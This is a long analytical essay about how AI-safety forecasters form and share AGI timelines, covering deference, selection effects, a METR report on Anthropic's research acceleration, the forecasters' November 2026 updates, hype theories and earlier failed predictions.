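A vivid story spreads further than a forecasting model, but readers can easily draw the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who defers to Kokotajlo because of *AI 2027* may remember only the year, when deferring to his full forecast would mean planning for a wide range of dates. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (2026), Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still.

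### Who is in the room?

A newcomer to an AI safety organization might find that most colleagues expect AGI within ten years. Even if those colleagues all reached their views independently, they may be a poor guide to what informed people think, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to take a job in AI safety.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI within ten years, and 30% of those 200 go into AI safety, along with 3% of the other 800. The field then has 60 people who expect AGI within ten years and 24 who don't. Even if nobody has changed their mind, 71% of the people in the field have short timelines, compared with 20% of the original 1,000 researchers.

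The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* shows how closely a selected group can agree. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of jobs. The median answer was 2033, and the middle half fell between 2031 and 2036. One commenter compared this with a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, whose middle half ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120. Different definitions and two years of progress must explain some of that gap, but the selection of respondents probably explains a large part of it.

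Another commenter described the summit's guests as a cluster centered on Constellation and Trajan House, shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford. The commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, given them memos by prominent members of the same group, polled them, and then reported that the field's leaders agreed. The complaint was mainly about priorities, since the memos promoted work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. An organiser accepted that the guests were a selected group but thought many had answered the survey before reading the memos. A third commenter suggested judging such events by whether they invite the strongest critics of the consensus from each rival camp, such as MIRI, academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI.

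Other pressures work in the opposite direction. People who don't want to sound like cranks may give later dates than they believe, and someone who expects AGI this year may see no point in attending a summit. Community members can also overreact to outsiders. One commenter on the October 2022 post called this "anti-deference" and gave the example of Gary Marcus. People in AI safety who don't take Marcus seriously may respond to his doubts by becoming even more confident that AGI is close.

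Lifland's old discount for selection was reasonable, but it is hard to know how large such a discount should be. Selection makes the number of people who agree less informative, but it doesn't weaken their arguments, which readers can judge on their merits.

### The case for deferring, and the case against

Nobody has time to investigate every important question. *The problem of graceful deference*, a November 2025 essay by the AI safety researcher Tsvi, lists some that people routinely leave to others, such as which foods are safe, what tariffs do to an economy and whether to get a vaccine. Timelines are at least as hard to investigate. A nurse deciding whether to retrain can't realistically check a model of AI progress, and will probably do better by trusting someone who has spent years working on one.

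But she still has to choose that person. The March 2026 essay notes that trusting Metaculus, Yudkowsky or a typical machine learning professor would lead to very different answers, and that each choice already involves a judgment about what makes someone an expert. The essay also describes a half-joking idea of assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it and planning a career around the result.

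The essay ultimately favors "mindful" deferring, which means learning enough about the arguments to understand why the experts believe what they do. Someone who knows only that Kokotajlo says 2030 can't tell whether news should change the date and has to wait for him to announce a new one. The essay also argues that the value of surveys and prediction markets depends on how independently their participants form their views.

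That last argument shows why an individual's interests can differ from the group's. In the cascade model, Carol is right to ignore her own clue, because following Ann and Bob makes her more likely to be correct, but everyone after her would have been better off if she had reported it. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that some people who decide early should do so without seeing what others chose, and call them "sacrificial lambs" because they accept a higher risk of error for everyone else's benefit. A forecasting group could do this easily by collecting written estimates before its members talk.

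People who work on AI risk full time have less excuse to defer than the nurse does. Tsvi wrote that an honest explanation for working on decision theory in 2016 would have begun with the fact that Yudkowsky was working on it. Tsvi thinks such deference led the field to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build AGI. Wei Dai, who had disagreed with several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgments at the time, replied that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have become an expert on these questions first. Tsvi answered that each question would take a whole career to master, and that a young person just starting out couldn't possibly do it. They agreed that people had deferred too much but disagreed about how much of that deference was avoidable.

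### Saying whom you defer to

The October 2022 post proposed that people who haven't formed their own view say whose view they are using. Instead of saying "median 2040", a person might say that they defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about timelines most, or that they have no view and don't know whom to trust. The post also suggested that people who ask about someone's timelines ask how that person arrived at them.

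This would prevent the mistake about the three friends. If each of them named the same argument, the listener would know to count it once and stop at 33%. It would also help critics. Tsvi, who thinks the community's agreement that AGI is less than a decade away is overconfident and partly unreal, would rather argue with a named person's position than with "an amorphous unaccountable ooze".

People can follow the norm only if they know whom they are deferring to. One commenter warned that someone who hears "AI is N years away" with technical reasons attached may think they are weighing the reasons when they are really trusting the speaker. The reasons they hear are also selected, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to pass on arguments for that view. Lifland's uncertainty about his own change of mind suggests that even people who keep records can have trouble knowing whom they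 are deferring to.

Another approach is to keep two forecasts, one based on a person's own reasoning and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. A commenter on Ord's essay, who put the chance that AI fully automates AI research within five years at 50%, usually states something close to the first "to avoid deference cascades". The commenter's second forecast would be a bit later and less certain. The first is more useful to another forecaster, who can combine it with other evidence without counting anyone's opinion twice, while the second is better for a friend who just wants to know what to plan for. A person who gives only one should say which it is, though the commenter admitted that the two are hard to separate after years of talking to other people about timelines.

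It isn't clear how many people have adopted the norm. Tsvi was still asking for much the same thing three years after the October 2022 post, which suggests it hadn't become routine. A commenter on that post proposed measuring how people defer by asking them for a probability, showing them someone else's, asking again, and comparing the new answer with the result of a standard rule, which is to multiply the two people's odds. Under that rule, a person at 20% who hears 80% should move to 50% (1/4 × 4/1 = 1). But the rule is only right if the two people have separate evidence, so friends who share an office would often move too far if they followed it.

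## Do forecasters change their minds together, and why?

In November 2026, several of the AI safety community's best-known forecasters shortened their timelines within about two weeks of one another. METR had just published a report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models, so the forecasters may all have been responding to the same evidence. Many of them also comment on one another's drafts, so some may have been responding to each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland have published long records of how their views changed, with examples of them responding to shared evidence and to other forecasters.

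### The forecasts since 2018

The dates in this table are medians, except in the last two rows.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AGI | 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | AGI | 2050 | unknown |
| 2021 | AGI | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | AGI | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
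| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | later than 2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |
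| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 (group's range) | 35–65% before 2028 (group's range) |

The early rows are rough because the AI Futures Project worked out Kokotajlo's first two medians from the probabilities he had given for 2040, and Lifland's 2021 figure was for transformative AI. The group now uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI. The April 2026 dates for TED-AI come from subtracting the year and a half that the group said its medians had moved.

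Between 2021 and April 2025, the gap between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's AGI medians shrank from 31 years to three. All of the narrowing came from Lifland, whose median moved 29 years earlier. But after they started drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024, Lifland's median got earlier while Kokotajlo's got a year later. Two people who read the same news separately will usually move in the same direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo both cited work on their team's timelines model as a reason for their changes. Early versions of the model gave Lifland earlier dates than he had expected. Kokotajlo wrote that his main reason for moving to 2028 was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, which became one version of the model. He added that he was probably open to it because of events such as a slowdown in pretraining.

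Both forecasts then lengthened through 2025, but for different reasons. In July, Lifland cited corrections to the model and "downlift", the possibility that AI tools slow programmers down. Kokotajlo lengthened his forecast in August after his conversation with Greenblatt. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt calculated that METR's time horizon had been doubling every 135 days that year, roughly 50% faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days. This pace still disappointed people who had thought 2025 might bring much larger jumps, so their forecasts could lengthen even as progress sped up.

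The reversal in April 2026 looks more like a response to shared evidence. METR (2026) had expanded its set of test tasks from 170 to 228, and the time horizon was growing faster on the new set. Three new models also continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Two weeks later, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. But the AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying, in public and in private, that automated research was coming even sooner than the project expected.

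In August the group described its timelines as not much changed, since both AC medians had moved by only about half a year. That update happens to show how much deference can be worth. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast and that an AC would make it 20 times as fast. On the group's uplift method, the gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction, implied a doubling every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months because, as Lifland and colleagues explain, he was partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. With five months, the method gives AC in May 2028, and with three and a half it would give November 2027. So on this method, trusting two colleagues added about six months. (His overall forecast also drew on a fuller model and other data.)

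### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data.

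The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

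Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR had confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and that METR's team disagreed about some points.

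Anthropic could redact non-public information, and did so for more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it aimed to remove anything that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

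The redactions matter most for the 80% figure. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the full report. She wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for blaming AI had been cut. Anyone who used the 80% figure was therefore deferring to METR, even if they worked through the rest carefully.

### From "twice as fast" to 2027

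The AI Futures Project published its new forecast five days later. The group first estimated how much of the doubling came from AI, and got a speed-up of 1.7. Taking 80% of the extra speed would give 1.8. If the causes multiply instead of adding, the speed-up is 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74, which is closer to the group's 1.7. Applying the multiplying method to METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.4.

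The group noted that 1.7 was higher than it had expected. In August, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November had been less than 4% under its most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's. The speedup also came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, although in August the group had judged that events overall were moving only 70–90% as fast as in that scenario.

Finally, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive:

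| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that researchers report in their own work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
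| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but most of the methods rely on data about Anthropic. If those data are misleading, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

The February date needs particular care because it comes from a small and unusual set of simulated futures. Even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% had such a large speed-up by November. When the forecasters also required the May speed-up to be only 1.2, the date became later. They were still working out why their model had been wrong, called that analysis highly preliminary, and said they had published quickly because the subject was urgent.

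When a model gives something less than a 4% chance and a report then suggests it has happened, either the model or the report may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster trusts the model completely and starts at 4%. If METR was ten times as likely to produce such an estimate when the speed-up was real as when it wasn't, they should move to 29%. To go much higher, they have to doubt the model or put a lot of trust in METR. The AI Futures Project had good reason to doubt its model, because it had always adjusted its models by judgment. But its forecast for 2027 still depends heavily on a number whose basis it couldn't inspect.

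### Who moved next

Cotra had reacted first, on November 6. She argued that if AI was doubling the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Training compute also contributes to progress, so better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding those algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra settled on roughly ten times, because ideas get harder to find. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

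On November 12, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated two conclusions that people were treating as one. He updated strongly towards AI research being fully automated soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. In his view, a doubling ruled out the claim that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop AI from speeding up research at all, but it didn't rule out a shortage later.

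The next day Patel, the podcast host who had helped launch *AI 2027*, published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Now he expected AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He had been changing his mind for three months, partly through debates with others and partly because of AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked, so METR's report can't have been the only cause.

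Christiano then told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had already been shortening his timelines, responded a day after the interview came out. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) said the interview added "further fuel" because Christiano's standing gave his words "considerable weight". Häggström was openly deferring to Christiano, although Christiano also gave arguments.

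Some forecasters still disagreed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040. Both agreed that even a 20% chance was high enough to need a serious plan, so the difference in their forecasts affected their advice less than Patel had expected.

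The press coverage was mixed. Chan and Huamani opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and later explained the redactions and the limit to well-specified tasks. Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, identified Christiano by a position he had only recently taken up. He was speaking on the podcast as a private citizen, but a reader could easily mistake the headline for a leak of what OpenAI believes. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), a story for the military news site Defense One, had a headline with the phrase "may arrive as soon as next year" about superintelligent AI, which could describe a 5% chance as well as a 50% one.

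People inside the community also simplified forecasts. Patel summarised Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence in 2027, although the AI Futures Project's published figure was a 35–65% chance of TED-AI, a less demanding milestone than superintelligence.

### Did they move too far, or too late?

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with it. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI may take over AI research, but think that mastering other kinds of work will require slow-to-collect data from those fields. METR's report has no evidence on that point.

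He is right about the report, but a person can still have good reason to move a TED-AI forecast earlier. Suppose two forecasters both come to think there is a 70% chance that SAR arrives early enough for TED-AI to follow before 2028. If it does, one forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that TED-AI follows in time, and the other thinks there is a 10% chance. Their forecasts for TED-AI before 2028 are then 42% and 7%. Both have learned the same thing from METR, and nearly all their disagreement comes from what they already believed.

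Tadepalli's second objection is that METR ruled out training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, so he thinks it very likely that Anthropic did. He uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he calculates that allowing for extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

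If Tadepalli is correct, Davidson's argument is also somewhat weaker, because progress that doubles while compute for experiments is growing unusually fast doesn't show that labor alone could have doubled it. But Tadepalli inferred the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it, and METR saw internal data that he didn't.

He also doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers many times faster. In informal Slack polls, staff reported a 12-fold speed-up, close to Cotra's figure of ten. Under Greenblatt's model, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its compute for experiments to giving up its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. In the same model, that corresponds to a speed-up of only 1.3 times.

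The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 1.3 figure excludes the gains from GPT-5.2, which was already useful, and the two companies may differ. Still, the gap between 12 and 1.3 shows how much the answer depends on the question. Tadepalli suspects that people who say they are 12 times as productive would not say they are 1,100% more productive.

Google DeepMind's results support the same conclusion. Tadepalli thinks the company's reported results on automating its own research look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic. He adds that its newest public models had nearly caught up with its rivals' anyway. That would be odd if the speed-up from AI now determined which company leads.

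This evidence is limited because Google DeepMind assessed itself, and an outside evaluator might have reached a different conclusion. Tadepalli also accepts that the company's unreleased models are probably still behind. But his complaint that people's updates are "suspiciously asymmetric" deserves an answer. Someone who shortens a forecast because one leading company has sped up should lengthen it at least slightly after seeing weaker signs of a speed-up at another.

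Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put SAR in that year at somewhat under 50%. He also thought that many of the same people should have updated months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both been saying that their internal progress was fast, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. He asked whether people had needed "three people from METR" to believe the companies. He made only minor updates himself.

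Many people could reasonably answer yes. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and invertedpassion (2026) points out in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that the company would benefit from appearing to accelerate. METR took no payment, and its review is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic had been exaggerating, at least in the summer. In August the company said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the same document said the speedup was plausibly more than twofold, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

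### How to tell herding from shared evidence

Ten new forecasts based on METR's report are not ten independent pieces of evidence, whether the forecasters copied each other, as in an information cascade, or separately drew the same conclusion from the report.

The order of events in November doesn't settle whether forecasters were responding to common evidence or herding. Most of them changed their forecasts soon after new evidence appeared, as they should if they were responding to it. But Häggström also updated soon after someone he admires, which is what herding should produce. So many posts and talks appeared within days of each other that a forecaster who updated on November 13 could have been responding to any of several.

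The acknowledgments show that some forecasters helped with others' work. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with her modeling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Four days later, Kokotajlo and Lifland published their own forecast, which used Davidson's model. Patel wrote parts of his essay with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. These people clearly did not interpret METR's report independently, though their help may have corrected errors as well as spread opinions.

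In September, before the report existed, Lambert (2026) offered a cultural explanation in *Where I stand on RSI*. He argued that San Francisco's competitive AI scene amplifies any concern about AI, and that staff at the leading companies were already very anxious a year earlier. If he is right, people were ready to be alarmed when they saw METR's numbers. That could explain why they reacted so strongly, but it doesn't explain the numbers themselves.

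Predictions made in advance are the best evidence against pure herding, because people who are merely following a mood don't usually have a record of expecting something else. Kokotajlo had written down the probability of such a large speed-up in his August model, and Greenblatt had publicly expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. Forecasters could extend this test by writing down now how they would respond if METR found a speed-up of 1.2 times, or of 2 times, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

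Outsiders' reactions would help most, but so far they are scattered. One of Patel's readers, who uses AI at work every day, replied that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel took the objection seriously in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026); he had argued for a year and a half that models' inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. But this reader's experience doesn't directly test METR's claim, because someone with access only to public models can't see what unreleased ones do inside Anthropic.

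A better test would use superforecasters and economists with few friends in AI safety. Researchers could give one group METR's report with every name removed, and another group only a list of well-known people who had changed their forecasts, with their new dates. If the first group changed their forecasts much more than the second, the report would be the main reason people changed their forecasts. If the list changed people's forecasts just as much, a forecast's popularity among experts would be a poor guide to how much evidence supported it.

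## Why are short timelines dismissed, and have the dismissals held up?

Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes a book talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry. The audience laughed when Wennerberg asked why people who protest data centers have so little to do with people who warn that AI could kill everyone. Wennerberg published the essay on November 11, 2026, a day after the AI Futures Project forecast an intelligence explosion in 2027, and wrote that very few people outside a small community take such warnings seriously.

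Some people dismiss short timelines because they think the forecasters have something to sell. Others think the forecasts sound like science fiction, or remember earlier ones that failed.

### Who gains from a near date?

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, published *The case for AGI by 2030*, which drew partly on the opinions of AI company heads. A commenter called this a weak opening because company heads are "outrageously motivated" to give the shortest timelines they can, and said nobody relies on crypto executives to predict crypto's future or on tobacco executives to judge tobacco's safety.

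*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) develops this suspicion into a theory. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Nobody can check such a promise, so it can attract money and attention for much longer than ordinary hype about a new product, which usually fades into disappointment.

On this account, uncertainty about AGI is useful to the people who promote it. AGI has no agreed definition, so a company can claim progress without passing any particular test. Nobody knows what AGI would be used for, so its promoters can present it as both a cure for disease and a threat to humanity. By contrast, a technology with one narrow job, such as insulin, can obviously fail. Companies and investors fill the gaps in what is known about AGI with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that people take seriously because they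 appear in technical papers and investment documents instead of novels.

Uncertainty about dates lets AI companies present AGI as both near and far. A near date gives investors a reason to hurry and governments a reason not to interfere, but the uncertainty keeps anyone from holding a company to it. In September 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is early 2030, and five thousand is 2038. The following April, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion. Altman also backs Worldcoin, which offers an identity and payment system for a world full of AI, so it sells protection against a problem that OpenAI is helping to create.

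Belsunces Gonçalves shows that vague dates can help companies, but not that companies choose their dates for that reason. The paper links changing timelines to funding cycles without comparing the two. Its examples come from different people talking about different milestones. One example, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, dates from 2011, long before the present investment boom. A proper test would check whether one person's date for one milestone moved more over several funding rounds than the dates of forecasters who weren't raising money.

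The theory is also hard to refute, because it can explain a near date as manufactured urgency and a distant one as a goal that keeps moving further away. It fits the shortest forecasts badly, though. Deep hype is supposed to avoid predictions that can soon be proved wrong, and a forecast of AGI for 2027 can be checked in 2028.

People's timelines also don't predict their views on regulation very well. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Altman warned about AI and Gary Marcus said AGI was not close, but both proposed rules for AI. Ben Goertzel, who helped coin the term AGI and promotes the technology, opposes regulating it.

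Marx makes a simpler version of the charge in a passage that Wennerberg quotes, calling the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products sound more powerful and draws attention away from ordinary harms. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, however, alarming headlines did not make people care less about immediate harms. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, instead argues that wealthy donors, many of them connected to effective altruism, have funded a network of organisations that promote fear of extinction. Some of these organisations do pay video creators, but the network's members mostly want to restrict the products that Marx thinks the story advertises.

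A clear motive for making a forecast doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Suppose a company head would say "AGI is coming soon" with 90% probability if it were true and 80% if it were false. A listener who starts at 20% should move only to 22%. The statement is very weak evidence that AGI is coming soon, but it is no reason to go below 20%, as people do when they treat hype as a sign that nothing is coming.

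It is more useful to ask people who don't share the motive. In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research thought transformative AI was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Metaculus users, who earn points for accuracy, expect AGI in about 2033. Coxon accused Anthropic of racing when he resigned, and Hinton left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. These people have interests too, since safety nonprofits depend on donors who worry about AI, but they don't need investors to believe a product is nearly finished. Sarma and colleagues count investment as some evidence for short timelines, because investors lose money if they are wrong.

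### Anthropic's early-2027 date

Anthropic is the best test case because, as far as Greenblatt knew, it was the only AI company with an official date. In March 2025 it told the White House's science office that it expected powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027". Amodei had described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

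Greenblatt took this to mean that powerful AI could do virtually all AI research without human help, virtually all the remote scientific work at any given company in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously has none of these abilities by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. Anthropic gave no probability, so Greenblatt assumed about 50%.

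To avoid waiting until 2027, he worked backwards from a system that finishes training that March. He mainly compressed the events of *AI 2027* into 60% of the time.

| Date | What Anthropic's prediction would roughly require |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
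| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, which would have put the company ahead of this schedule. But in August the AI Futures Project recorded lower estimates. Kokotajlo, who had also considered less favorable evidence, put the figure at two, and Greenblatt put it at 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast, but even that is well short of AI doing all the research. The prediction looks more likely to fail than to come true, but it has seven months left.

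Greenblatt's own figure of 6% may have been too low. He argued that powerful AI by early 2027 would need progress far above trend, and his trend had AI completing three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI reached that point in April. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 Redwood Research post, says its writer had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025 but now expected it to be much faster.

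The outcome will be weaker evidence about either forecaster than people may expect. Someone who trusts a 50% forecast and a 6% forecast equally should put about 35% of their trust in the 50% forecast if powerful AI doesn't arrive in time (0.5 ÷ 1.44), and 89% if it does (0.5 ÷ 0.56). Greenblatt made a similar point, that a well-judged 50% forecast often fails, but he thought it very important that people who had made this one admit the failure.

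Anthropic's date may already have slipped. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that powerful AI was likely if AI's scaling laws, the steady gains from more computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". That means mid-2027 to mid-2028. In March 2025 the expected wait was about one and a half to two years, so it had barely shortened in 15 months. The deep hype theory would predict this, although Amodei's wording is loose and honest forecasts often slip by a few months. A commenter on the Redwood Research post had guessed that early 2027 was a "slightly stale" company line, which Anthropic would either update or quietly drop.

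Anthropic did not use its predicted date for powerful AI to ask for light regulation. Amodei says it has pushed for transparency laws and limits on chip exports, though the export limits also hold back foreign competitors. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) highlighted a different inconsistency, that Anthropic was speeding up while Amodei called for a slowdown. That supports Coxon's complaint about racing, but it isn't a reason to doubt the date, because a company that privately thought powerful AI was decades away would have less reason to race.

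### Forecasts that sound like prophecy

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) also blames some of the people who warn about AI. He says that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. He argues that they made a backlash inevitable by using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action without enough evidence. Amodei also draws on science fiction and fantasy himself. This essay opens with a scene from *Contact*, a film about a message from aliens, and his June essay opens with two hobbits and a talking tree.

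A forecast that resembles a film is no less likely to come true, but the resemblance gives people a reason to ask whether the forecaster means it. In 2025 a critic asked whether *AI 2027* reflected an honest belief in such a short timeline or used a date chosen to scare people. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, answered that he had believed it. By then he gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and said it had been nice, psychologically, for his timelines to be lengthening again.

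He answers the charge of prophecy by writing scenarios that people can check. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe writing a detailed scenario, waiting to see whether events roughly follow it and how fast, and then moving the remaining dates accordingly. They publish their results in a spreadsheet.

A story is harder to check than a number. The forecasting company FutureSearch found an "unnerving number of parallels" between *AI 2027* and real events, but said it couldn't measure how many details were right. In the scenario, the Defense Department starts hiring the leading AI company directly, and in July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department. People who search a long story for matches will find some, and may overlook the details that don't match.

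Wennerberg thinks outsiders are put off less by the story than by the way forecasters behave. After the November forecast, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote a long, carefully qualified post saying there was perhaps a 20% chance that within a year AI would leave readers dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Joe Bernstein, a New York Times reporter, questioned how anyone could believe this and respond with a post like that. Wennerberg says most people who believed it would be frantic, and adds, "I wouldn't be making pretty charts about it!"

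Wennerberg contrasts the researchers with Stop AI, a protest group whose members have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates. Nobody doubts that the protesters mean it, but Wennerberg also says they seem to have been driven slightly mad. People doubt forecasters' sincerity when they stay calm, but the Stop AI example suggests that panicking would make people doubt their judgment instead.

Wennerberg also suspects that forecasters enjoy the apocalypse a little. In *AI 2040*, the plan its writers prefer ends with a party on the night people hand control to a superintelligence, while the option of never building one gets a few short paragraphs. This is a fair point about the writing, but the writers say they gave that option less space because they think it is unrealistic. Wennerberg sets aside whether the forecasts are true, and enjoying the story would not make a forecaster's timeline wrong.

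### What if 2027 passes quietly?

People who remember earlier failed predictions about AI can reasonably doubt new ones. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. In 1988 Moravec predicted that AGI was 22 years away, and by 1999 he thought it was 41 years away. Hinton suggested in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Several companies promised self-driving cars between 2017 and 2022 and then gave up.

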